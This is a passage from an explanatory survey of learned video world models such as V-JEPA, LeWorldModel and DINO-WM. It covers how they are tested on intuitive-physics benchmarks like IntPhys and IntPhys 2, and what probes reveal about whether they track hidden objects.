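V-JEPA outputs only one prediction, even when several futures are possible. *VJEPA* (2026), which introduces a different, probabilistic model despite the similar name, points out this limitation. Dreamer can sample one future in which the ball comes out and another in which it stops behind the screen, while V-JEPA has to represent both with one set of numbers.

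### LeWorldModel and DINO-WM

LeWorldModel does without the slow copy and the stop-gradient. Its encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, and its predictor computes the next 192 from the recent ones and the robot's action. Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with an extra term in the loss:

loss = ‖predicted z − actual z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of latent states from many frames, and SIGReg measures how far their distribution is from a multidimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Because this is hard to test directly in 192 dimensions, the program projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions, measures how far the projected values in each direction are from an ordinary bell curve, and averages the results. This method relies on a theorem that two distributions are the same if their projections match in every direction. An encoder that always outputs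 the same numbers produces a single spike in every direction and gets a large penalty, so collapse no longer minimises the loss.

The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without rewards. It doesn't have to reconstruct images during training, but Maes and colleagues later trained a separate decoder that could reconstruct the scene from the 192 numbers. When they decoded the model's predictions of a robot arm moving a cube, the overall layout was right, but finer details such as the gripper's angle were partly lost.

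DINO-WM avoids collapse more simply, by freezing DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on more than 100 million pictures. Only the predictor is trained. It learns to predict the DINOv2 features of each patch in the next frame from the current features and the action. The targets can't collapse because the encoder that produces them doesn't change. But the learned world model can only use distinctions already present in DINOv2's features. If those features don't distinguish an open box from a closed one, training the predictor won't add the difference.

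Freezing also affects computation and robustness. LeWorldModel describes a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM and plans up to 48 times faster. But *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in objects' appearance harmed LeWorldModel's planning far more than DINO-WM's, probably because DINOv2 had learned from much more varied images.

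The same two-stage method turns V-JEPA 2 into a robot controller. Assran and colleagues froze its video encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot recordings. To direct the arm, they give the system a picture of the desired result, which for the robot in the room could be a photograph of the ball in the box. The system searches for a sequence of actions predicted to lead to a latent state close to the picture's, carries out the first action, and plans again.

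### The argument for predicting representations

LeCun and colleagues argue that a model of the world shouldn't try to predict everything. Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, give the example of a field of grass. A model trained to predict pixels has to account for the position of every blade, which nobody can predict. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can leave the blades out of its representation and keep the path of a moving object, such as a ball that a robot needs to track.

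This also underlies their distinction between a world model and a video generator. Under the definition LeCun gave ABC News, a world model has to predict the consequences of an agent's actions but doesn't have to produce a picture of them. A video generator has to produce a convincing picture and may not take actions as input. Assran and colleagues complain that research on generators for robots has often judged them by how realistic their videos look, not by how well a robot can plan with them. Zidan and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether OpenAI's video generator Sora counts as a world model.

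Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a talk in Paris where LeCun made a separate argument, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun's company AMI builds world models for this reason. But the argument supports learning from video instead of text, which video generators also do, so it doesn't favor AMI's world models over them.

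The evidence on whether predicting representations works better than predicting pixels is mixed. Bardes and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict representations, then froze both and trained a small classifier on top of each. On Kinetics, a set of videos of human actions where recognizing the action often depends on which objects are present, the network trained on representations scored 73.7% and the one trained on pixels 68.6%. On a set that depends more on motion, the scores were 66.2% and 66.0%. When the researchers instead continued training the entire networks on Kinetics, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. Predicting representations seems to make useful information easier to extract, but the network trained on pixels either had much of the same information or could quickly learn it.

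Dreamer's results support the opposite view, since Dreamer 3 relies heavily on reconstructing the image. Zenke Lab says that earlier attempts to remove reconstruction consistently did worse on difficult benchmarks, and offers its own variant, Dreamer-CDP, designed to work without it. Dreamer 4 also makes it harder to separate generators strictly from world models, because it can generate Minecraft video in real time in response to a player's controls, and an agent can learn to act inside it.

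Leaving out whatever is hard to predict can also remove details that matter. If the ball is small and bounces erratically, an encoder trained to produce predictable representations may leave it out, much as it does the blades of grass. A robot whose job is to keep that ball in a box would need to track it, and the low prediction error would not reveal the omission.

### What the designers still choose

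Papers often describe these systems as learning from scratch or from raw pixels. The systems' designers don't list any objects, but they still build in several priors.

V-JEPA divides video into a fixed grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, so a clip of 16 frames at its standard resolution becomes 1,568 patches. If a ball is smaller than a patch, its starting representation also includes part of the background, such as the floor. The network also receives the position of each patch in space and time, so it doesn't have to learn that video has two dimensions of space and one of time.

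Frame rate and clip length limit which events the network can learn about. V-JEPA 2's robot version uses four frames per second, so a ball rolling at 1 metre per second moves 25 centimetres between frames, and a bounce off the side of the box will usually happen between two frames. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the frame rate is the main reason for V-JEPA's weak results on collisions. The original V-JEPA trained on clips of about three seconds. If a ball stays behind a screen for five seconds, no clip shows it both disappearing and coming back. Assran and colleagues lengthened the clips to 16 seconds for the last phase of training and saw no benefit from longer ones on their tests, which measured how well the model recognises objects and actions.

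The shape of the mask is also a prior, because it determines which parts of the data the network must infer from which others. For example, a mask that covers the same area throughout a clip is a little like a stationary screen in front of the scene.

People also choose the videos, and their choices affect how well the model performs. Assran and colleagues set the proportions of V-JEPA 2's sources by hand. About 19% of the training samples came from a collection with over a million hours of YouTube video, and nearly 6% came from just 168 hours of people handling objects. They also filtered the YouTube videos to resemble a few smaller collections, partly to remove cartoons and clip art. Removing cartoons presumably affects the physics the model learns, because cartoon characters can run off a cliff and hang in the air. When Bardes and colleagues added the videos of people handling objects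 to a set of action videos, accuracy on the motion test rose from 63.2% to 67.4%, but accuracy on Kinetics fell from 75.8% to 72.9%.

Latent states vary greatly in size. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers for each frame (1,408 at each position in a 16 by 16 grid), while LeWorldModel uses 192. A smaller latent state forces the encoder to discard more information. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel performed worse when its latent state was too small, but stopped improving beyond a certain size. LeWorldModel's bell-curve requirement is also a prior. The model did worse than its competitors in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms, and Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple world varies in too few ways to fill 192 dimensions evenly, as the bell curve requires.

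None of these choices specifies objects such as balls, so they are much weaker assumptions than ADEPT's physics engine or even a set of slots. They still determine what the system can learn, and they are easier to overlook because nobody writes them down as claims about the world.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Some agents learn directly which action to take in each situation, without a component designed as a world model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must still have learned to predict its environment.

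Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, such as "open the box, then put the ball in, then close the lid", or a choice between sequences. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent: for every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. The theorem states that an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

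|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that closing the lid keeps the ball in the box with probability 0.9 and that δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 21 steps, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals of 201 steps. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. For example, an observer could let the robot bet on whether the ball will stay in more than k times or at most k times in 20 attempts at closing the lid. If the true probability is 0.9, an ideal robot takes the first bet when k is 17 and the second when k is 18. The switch at 18 out of 20 reveals the probability without the robot having to report an estimate.

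The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where a ball can break for good. The agent must also observe the complete state, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot whose ball is behind a screen. Rare events can be missing from the model of any imperfect agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it is optimal. In their experiments, however, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

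The observer supplies the states, so the theorem doesn't reveal the agent's own concepts. The observer lists states such as "ball in box" before asking the first question, then uses that list to state the goals and write down the recovered probabilities. Two robots that make the same choices will yield the same model, even if one uses a rule base with a symbol for the ball and the other uses 192 unlabelled numbers. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed for prediction, but finding out how a particular agent divides up the world requires other methods, such as probes of its latent state.

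## How well do learned models do on tests of intuitive physics?

An experimenter can't ask V-JEPA whether a ball hidden behind a screen still exists, because the model outputs only unlabelled numbers. Developmental psychologists can't ask infants either, so they use the violation-of-expectation test, in which they show an infant a possible event and an impossible one and check whether the impossible one causes more surprise.

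For example, infants watch two scenes in which a ball rolls behind a screen. In the first, the ball comes out the other side, and in the second, it never does. If infants look longer at the second scene, researchers infer that the infants expected the ball to come out. But infants may also look longer at a scene because it is brighter or busier, so experimenters usually begin with several ordinary trials to get the infants used to the display.

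### From looking time to prediction error

For a model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido and colleagues give V-JEPA a few frames of a clip as context, have it predict the latent state of the frames that follow, and compare the prediction with the encoded real frames:

surprise at time t = ‖P(E(context)) − Ē(future)‖₁

Here E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the slow copy of the encoder. The program moves this window forward two frames at a time, measures at each step, and averages the results over the whole clip. The model gets a pair of clips right if the impossible clip has the higher average, so guessing gives 50%.

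In the V-JEPA tests on IntPhys, the oldest of the four benchmarks below, each window is 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, or about two seconds. Suppose a clip of the ball and the screen contains ten windows. Eight end before the ball should come out, so they are identical in the possible and impossible versions and have the same surprise, say 0.56. The last two start while the ball is still visible and end after it should have come out. If the model predicts a ball at the far edge of the screen, the surprise in these two windows might stay at 0.56 in the possible version and rise to 0.61 in the impossible one. The model then passes, with averages of 0.56 and 0.57. V-JEPA's real averages for object permanence on IntPhys were also about 0.56 and 0.57, so a correct answer can depend on a very small gap.

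Averaging surprise over the whole clip can also hide where it comes from. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured surprise only at the time and place of the violation, which changed the result for one V-JEPA model on 28.7% of pairs.

One pair is not enough, because a model might have a higher error for an empty floor whether or not a ball should be there. IntPhys and its successor therefore show each scene in four versions. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. The ball should change course if the brick is there and roll straight on if it isn't, and the four versions show both outcomes with and without the brick. A model that always has a higher error when the ball changes course gets one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. *When Does Latent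 Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports this kind of bias in V-JEPA 2, which had a higher error for a falling ball that stopped than for one that kept falling, whether there was a platform or a hole beneath it.

### The four benchmarks

IntPhys uses simple simulated scenes in which objects pass behind screens. It tests object permanence (things don't appear from nowhere or vanish), continuity (things don't jump from one place to another) and shape constancy. The clips come in pairs that match pixel for pixel, except that one clip violates a principle. The public part has about 360 videos, and the answers for a further test set are private.

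GRASP also uses simulated videos, about 4,000 of them, and covers more principles. It adds colour constancy, gravity, support (an object pushed off a platform falls), solidity (objects can't pass through each other), inertia (objects don't change direction for no reason) and collision (an object moves when another hits it). GRASP is meant for judging single videos rather than pairs. Garrido and colleagues found that even untrained networks could exploit unintended differences between some of its videos.

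InfLevel-lab, the part of InfLevel that researchers use for this test, has about 4,000 real videos of objects in a laboratory. It covers permanence, gravity and solidity. For gravity and solidity, the model first needs to see a separate event that shows the objects' relevant properties, because without it nobody could tell which outcome is impossible.

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos made with a game engine, with realistic lighting and, in the harder scenes, cluttered backgrounds. It tests permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. In every scene, something is hidden, either behind another object or because the camera has turned away. The videos last about ten seconds, and objects can stay hidden for longer than in the other three benchmarks. The answers for 344 of the videos are private, so researchers have to submit their model's answers to Meta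 FAIR's leaderboard to get a score on them.

### What V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on the first three benchmarks in early 2025. V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. They also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models (which also take images or video as input), Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models have no comparable prediction error, so they were shown both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. All three of these models did only slightly better than untrained networks.

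Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained networks, which have random weights. Such networks have learned nothing about physics, so if they score above 50%, the videos must contain clues unrelated to physics. They averaged about 51% on IntPhys but between 54% and 58% on the GRASP principles for which the paper gives figures. V-JEPA's 66% on GRASP is therefore less impressive than it would be if untrained networks scored 50%.

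The researchers then trained a somewhat smaller V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos and compared it with the untrained networks on each principle. On IntPhys, it scored between 84% and 86% on all three principles. On GRASP, it did significantly better than the untrained networks on permanence, continuity, support, gravity and inertia, with scores ranging from 62% for inertia to 98% for support. It did not do significantly better on colour constancy, solidity or collision. On InfLevel, it did better on permanence (72% against 53%) but not on gravity or solidity.

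The robot needs permanence while the ball is behind the screen. Once the ball is in the box, it also needs solidity, because a box can hold a ball only if the ball can't pass through its sides. The smaller V-JEPA improved on permanence in all three benchmarks, but not on solidity in either of the two that test it. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn about them.

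After training on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, V-JEPA got over 70% of pairs right on every principle in IntPhys. A version with only 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Hiding random patches during training, instead of large blocks, lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. The choice of videos mattered more, since a model trained only on short clips of people moving objects scored close to chance.

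Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge, the innate systems that Spelke attributes to infants. Their results support this for machines, at least for the principles on which V-JEPA did well. The results are weaker evidence about infants because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model with 128 hours of footage saw each hour about 2,000 times.

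The scores also partly reflect favourable settings. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best score. They say this measures the best performance the model can reach, and acknowledge that nobody tells an infant which principle an experiment is testing. On IntPhys they could avoid the choice by taking the lowest surprise over all context lengths. With one fixed length for every principle, V-JEPA's scores fell slightly but stayed well above chance. V-JEPA also matched or beat human volunteers at judging videos one at a time on IntPhys's private test set.

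Among fixed context lengths, V-JEPA did best with two frames, from which it predicted the next 14. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA is better at predicting far ahead from frames that show the ball than at remembering a ball that has already disappeared. If they are right, V-JEPA can pass an object permanence test without tracking the ball while it is hidden.

They also argue that predicting in a learned representation explains the difference. Later results complicate this claim. Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos, a video generator whose tokens preserve most visible detail, scored 85% on IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 scored 87%, below the original V-JEPA's 98%. VideoMAEv2 scored only 59%, so some ways of predicting a video's appearance work much better than others.

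### Near chance on IntPhys 2

On IntPhys 2, the advantage mostly disappears. V-JEPA fell to 54% on the main set of 1,012 videos, and Cosmos to 49%. V-JEPA 2 did best with 57.5%, followed by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with 55.6%. People scored 96.4%, based on the majority vote of three annotators. They did so even though they judged each video separately, while V-JEPA and the other predictive models compared pairs.

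Even the models' small margins over 50% may be partly luck. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. On the main set of 506 pairs, the best of twelve independent runs of random guessing would average nearly 54%, which is what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. Runs of the same model are not independent, so reporting the best one probably raised the scores by less than this. On the private set, where each model had only one run, V-JEPA 2 got 56.4%, or 97 of 172 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. People scored 92.4% on the same videos.

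Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether the problem lies in the training videos. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from head cameras worn by three young children, then compared it with three existing models on IntPhys 2:

| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 0.54 |
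| VideoMAE | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.50 |

The model trained on the least video scored highest, but the differences are too small to rank the four. That model also scored over 70% on IntPhys in Garrido and colleagues' experiments. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements. But their experiment can't show that the training data is irrelevant, because every model scored too close to chance to tell which had learned more.

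The drop between the two versions of IntPhys also has several possible causes. One is memory, because the original V-JEPA has no record of a ball that has been hidden for longer than its three-second clips. A model could fail for this reason even if its expectations about hidden balls were correct. *HERA* (2026) describes a memory add-on that stores early views of objects for the predictor to use later, but it scored only 54.4% on IntPhys 2, which suggests that longer memory, at least in this form, is not enough on its own. Bordes and colleagues found no consistent difference between fixed and moving cameras, so camera movement is probably not the main cause. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that even probes trained to pick out the impossible videos reach only about 55–68% accuracy.

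The choice of settings also has a large effect. V-JEPA 2 models of the same size scored 57.5% in Bordes and colleagues' tests, 52% in Su and colleagues' and 49.6% in a comparison from October 2026.

### Learning from a child's point of view

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had more success with 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 children. Their model receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the model can use the few patches from the second mainly to infer what has moved.

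After training, the researchers probe the model by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions before and after the change. To find the outline of the ball, for example, they shift a small patch of it in the second frame. The model predicts that the rest of the ball moves with the patch while the floor stays still. A simple program then marks everything that moved as one object. The model has no slots and was given no labelled examples of objects, but on a standard test of this skill it does about as well as some systems trained on large collections of hand-labelled images.

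Aw and colleagues tested physical understanding with short scenes of a hand acting on one or two objects. The scenes covered whether an object moves as a whole, whether one object supports another, and whether a push passes from one object to the next. Their model scored close to 100% in most categories, as did V-JEPA 2. When the researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on the children's videos instead, it did not reach that level. A version of their model trained on 132 hours of video from a single child performed about as well as the full version on most tasks.

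These results don't contradict those of Su and colleagues, because the test is much easier. The model sees where the hand ends up, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is. The test also leaves out object permanence, which requires memory over many frames. So the model may be able to pick out the ball and predict how it moves when pushed, but with only two frames, it can't remember a ball that went behind the screen a few seconds ago. Still, the results show that 132 hours of one child's experience can be enough to learn a good deal about visible objects. Because the model predicts pixels, its results are also further evidence against the view that this approach is a dead end.

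### Asking in words

Multimodal language models can answer questions, so researchers can test them more directly. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) placed scanned objects in 3D reconstructions of real places and simulated them falling, colliding and deforming. Because the simulator records every force and position, a program can generate questions with known answers. Each of the 141,000 questions has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

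Cavada and colleagues tested 56 models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 did best overall, with the open model InternVL2.5-78B close behind. Most others scored between 25% and 35%. On questions about objects that had gone out of view, the largest open models, one from each family, averaged 27%, barely above guessing, though the best open models reached around 45%. Models were better at naming an object's material (43% on average) than at estimating properties such as its density.

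A few models did better when the researchers blanked out the part of the image that the question was about. Those models were probably relying on what they had learned from text, such as that balls are often made of rubber, rather than on the image. A low score on NewtPhys can also have causes other than a poor understanding of physics, because the objects are often small and some questions ask for quantities that many people would struggle to estimate by eye.

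### Scores in late 2026

Language models have improved slowly on IntPhys 2. *PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most recent comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.8%, about four points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 scored 53.6%, about one point more than GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, so the strongest current models may do better.

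New video models perform similarly. In *PhiZero*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to turn the changes in a video into a sequence of learned symbols and to estimate how likely each sequence is. The system chose the video it rated more likely in each pair and got 56.3% right, slightly below V-JEPA 2's best result.

| System | Judges | Score on IntPhys 2 (main set) | Reported by |
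|---|---|---|---|
| People | single videos | 96.4% | Bordes and colleagues |
| PhysTrace, using Qwen 3.8 | pairs | 67.2% | Yoo and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | single videos | 59.8% | Yoo and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | pairs | 57.5% | Bordes and colleagues |
| PhiZero | pairs | 56.3% | Shang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | single videos | 53.6% | Yoo and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.8 | single videos | 53.5% | Yoo and colleagues |

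PhysTrace compares two videos, which is easier than judging one, and this explains part of its lead over the language models. Its method also contributes. A language model processes each video in two-second windows and keeps a written record of what has happened. For each new window, it uses the record to describe what should be visible. A second model scores how well the description fits the actual video, and the system picks the video with the worst single mismatch as the impossible one.

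PhysTrace scored 50.4% without the written record, 64.6% with a record of everything, and 67.2% when the language model recorded only new events. An entry might be "a ball rolled behind the screen". PhysTrace therefore represents the hidden ball both in the latent state of a video model and in words, using an ontology that the language model learned from people.

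## Do high scores mean that the model has a concept of an object?

A model can get an IntPhys pair right because it predicted that a hidden ball would still be there, or because something else in the impossible video was harder to predict. Since Garrido and colleagues reported V-JEPA's high scores, several studies have examined the latent states that produce such scores. They suggest that the scores don't reliably show what a model represents about a hidden ball.

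A fact such as "there is a ball behind the screen" can be decodable, used, or kept. It is decodable if a probe can read it from a latent state. The predictor uses it if a change in the fact leads to the right change in its predictions. The model keeps it if it stays available after the ball has gone out of view. A decodable fact isn't necessarily used or kept. For example, a robot that saved every camera image to a disk would have a decodable record of the ball, even if its predictor never read the disk.

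### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar designed a test of what V-JEPA 2's predictor retains about a hidden ball. They call it a belief probe, although it mostly works by comparing latent states and not by training a classifier. It has five steps:

1. A program renders two videos of a ball rolling along a row. They are identical up to a certain moment, after which the ball rolls on in one video and vanishes in the other.
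2. The researchers delete every patch along the ball's path from that moment on. The remaining patches are the same for both videos, and V-JEPA 2's encoder processes only these.
3. The predictor fills in latent states for the deleted patches.
4. The encoder separately processes both complete videos, which gives the true latent states of the deleted patches with and without the ball.
5. At the place where the ball should be by then, the program checks which of the two the prediction is closer to.

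If ẑ is the prediction, the ball counts as present when

‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ < ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁

The deleted patches take the place of the screen. Xie and Alanwar repeat the test on 60 scenes with different ball sizes and numbers of moving distractors. For every two frames, or 0.27 seconds, they report the share of scenes in which the ball counts as present. A belief of 0.9 therefore means that the ball counted as present in 90% of scenes, not that the model gave it a 90% chance of being present.

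For the middle-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models tested, the belief was 0.92 in the first step after the ball disappeared and 0.00 in the next, 0.27 seconds later. In a control where the program never drew a ball, it was 0.30 and then 0.00. By the second step, the belief had also fallen to 0.00 in the smallest model and 0.17 in the largest, so using a bigger model didn't solve the problem.

The models did somewhat better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared. From about half a second on, the ball counted as present in 41% of scenes on average for the middle model, and in 16% and 13% for the others. However, a program that copied the latent state from the last frame in which the ball was visible would have scored 97–98%.

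The robot's job depends more on the box than on the screen, and the results for the box were worse. Xie and Alanwar drew an opaque box that closed over the ball, either stayed still or carried the ball along, and later opened. For a moving box, the belief was 0.05 when the box opened after half a second and 0.00 when it opened after two seconds. For a stationary box, the belief never exceeded 0.17.

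### The encoder and the predictor

The encoder is not the weak point, at least in these rendered scenes. A linear probe on its latent states detects a visible ball with 1.00 accuracy, even when the ball's radius is only four pixels. After the box has closed and moved away, a probe on the patches that show the box still detects whether a ball is inside, with 0.91–1.00 accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds.

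Xie and Alanwar then applied the encoder's own probe to the predictor's output. In scenes where the box opens, the probe detected the ball 2% of the time after half a second and never after longer delays. So the probe could decode the fact from the encoder, but the predictor made very little use of it.

Even the encoder's result doesn't show that it remembers the ball. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its representation of the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames in which the ball was visible. The result doesn't show that any information about the ball would remain once those frames dropped out of the clip. The encoder also did much worse on real video. When Xie and Alanwar edited a coin onto an open palm in real recordings, a probe detected whether the coin was there with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once the hand had closed.

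The predictor doesn't lose the ball completely, either. To measure what remains, Xie and Alanwar placed each prediction on a line between the two true latent states:

α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

An α of 0 corresponds to the video without the ball, and an α of 1 to the video with it. Half a second after a moving ball disappeared, α was 0.43. For comparison, it was 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last visible frame. Almost three seconds after the ball disappeared, α was still 0.33. The prediction therefore contains a trace of the ball at its expected position, but this trace is usually too weak to count as a ball.

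This might partly reflect V-JEPA 2's training loss, which favours the median of the possible outcomes. A predictor that in effect gave the ball a 40% chance of being in a certain spot could output something close to plain floor there. Xie and Alanwar say working out how their measures relate to belief would require a test on a predictor with known probabilities.

### Is the test fair to V-JEPA 2?

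One possible objection is that the belief probe uses a mask unlike those V-JEPA 2 was trained with. The training masks hide most of the video, and the same area in every frame, whereas the main test hides only the ball's path, and only from a certain moment on. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with a mask like those in training. With a block hidden in every frame and the rest visible, the belief for the middle-sized model was 0.52 one step after the ball entered the block, and at most 0.30 after that. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the frame, the same model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes still lost it almost immediately.

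A plausible explanation is that the predictor fills a small gap from whatever surrounds it at the same instant, and relies on the past only when it has little other information. In another test, which fits this explanation, the researchers made the ball visible again in the last four frames, so that a system tracking it could infer where it had been in between. Only the step right next to the reappearance changed, from 0.00 to 0.15. But they did not isolate the cause, and a robot's camera usually shows most of the room around the screen.

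Other kinds of model have similar trouble. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, kept only the largest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds. Cosmos assigns probabilities to the tokens it predicts, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to a ball and to an empty space when the box opened. After the ball had spent about a second in a stationary box, Cosmos favoured the ball more than in a control in 97% of scenes. With a moving box, the figure fell to 53%, which is about chance.

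The result depends heavily on the control. In the control above, a ball leaves the picture just as the box closes. When the researchers instead compared the moving box with a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in 90% of scenes. It apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, because there had been one, but did not connect it to the box. A goal of keeping the ball in the box depends on that connection.

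Other groups test models' memory using the videos they generate. *World Observer* (2026) describes three recent benchmarks of this kind, including one in which the camera turns away from a scene and later returns. In all three, a vision-language model judges whether the reappearance looks natural. *World Observer* argues that such a judge can't verify where an object moved while it was out of view. For example, a ball could look natural when it reappears but be in the wrong place.

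### What training can add

Xie and Alanwar also tried to teach the predictor that boxes keep their contents. They froze the encoder and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The belief that the ball was in a moving box rose from at most 0.05 to 1.00 for delays of up to 2.9 seconds. It stayed at 0.00 when there had never been a ball or when the ball had left the picture.

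The perfect score is not very surprising, since the same program generated the training and test scenes. With natural video as the background, the belief was still 0.85–0.97. But retraining may have made the predictor too ready to assume that the ball is still there. When the last frames of a video showed an empty floor where a rolling ball should have been, the retrained predictor still filled in a ball for most of the gap before those frames. A robot needs to retain the ball's location without ignoring evidence that it has changed.

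An experiment with the coin shows the same danger. Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on clips of real hands that either held a coin when they closed or had never held one. It learned to predict a coin in the reopened hand if the hand had held one earlier, but it did so even in every test clip where somebody had taken the coin away before the hand closed. They fixed this by adding clips of removed coins and some box scenes to the training data, and by training the encoder too. The model then got every case right on eight new clips, three of which had a version with the coin removed.

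The effects of longer training on ordinary video depended on the masks and the data. These experiments used the smallest model, which at first kept a moving ball for only one step. After 16,000 more training steps with masks covering the same area in every frame, it kept the ball for 1.1–1.3 seconds when trained on videos of people and robots handling objects, and for 1.6 seconds when trained on internet clips. It still usually lost a ball that had stopped. When the training also included masks that began partway through a clip, the model kept a stopped ball to the end but tended to freeze a moving one where it had last been visible.

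Mask type alone doesn't seem to determine what a model remembers. On synthetic scenes, the three mask types that Xie and Alanwar tried gave similar results, with models keeping track of the hidden moving ball for 1.3–1.6 seconds. The successful 16,000-step runs also used the same type of mask as V-JEPA 2's original training, which had not produced this memory. The new runs differed from that training in clip length, masking ratio and other ways, and nobody has tested which difference matters. Their success does show that predicting latent states doesn't in itself prevent a model from keeping track of a hidden ball.

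All the belief measurements for balls come from one rendering program, with a single speed, rigid boxes and simple backgrounds. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the two-video test on real footage of objects passing behind one another. For most of the retraining, they also didn't measure how much other abilities declined.

### Better scores without better memory

The training on boxes also raised the middle model's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. This gain is not good evidence that the benchmark measures object permanence, because training on the same kind of scenes without masks over the box's contents raised the score to 94.3%, and the resulting model still mostly lost track of a ball in a closed box.

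Xie and Alanwar trained two more versions, one on scenes where nothing moves and one on scenes where every object jumps to a random place in each frame. They scored every version in two ways. The first gives the model two frames of context and averages its surprise. The second tries several context lengths and takes the lowest surprise, as Garrido and colleagues did on IntPhys.

| Extra training for the predictor | Belief in a moving ball after 1.07 s | IntPhys, two-frame rule | IntPhys, lowest-surprise rule |
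|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Objects move normally | 0.88 | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 0.18 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Objects jump at random | 0.58 | 88.7% | 91.0% |

Training on scenes with jumping objects, where only the background persists, still improved the score on a benchmark of persistence. Under the two-frame rule, this improvement was nearly half as large as the one from training on normal movement, so a good part of the improvement from normal movement probably comes from getting used to computer-rendered pictures. The model trained on motionless scenes came close to the best score, although it was much worse than the other two retrained models at keeping a moving ball.

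The scoring rule can reverse a result. Training the smallest model with the mixture of masks lowered its score from 61.4% to 53.1% under the two-frame rule, but raised it from 45.0% to 63.1% under the lowest-surprise rule. The models that could detect whether a real hand still held a coin scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys under the two-frame rule, far below chance, meaning that their measured surprise was higher for the possible video in most pairs.

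Xie and Alanwar's version of the lowest-surprise rule doesn't reproduce the published V-JEPA scores of 87–98%, perhaps because it searches over fewer settings. The reversals may therefore reflect their version of the rule as much as the benchmark. But the mismatch between belief and score also appears under the simpler two-frame rule, so for these models at least, a higher IntPhys score is weak evidence of better memory.

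### Where the surprise comes from

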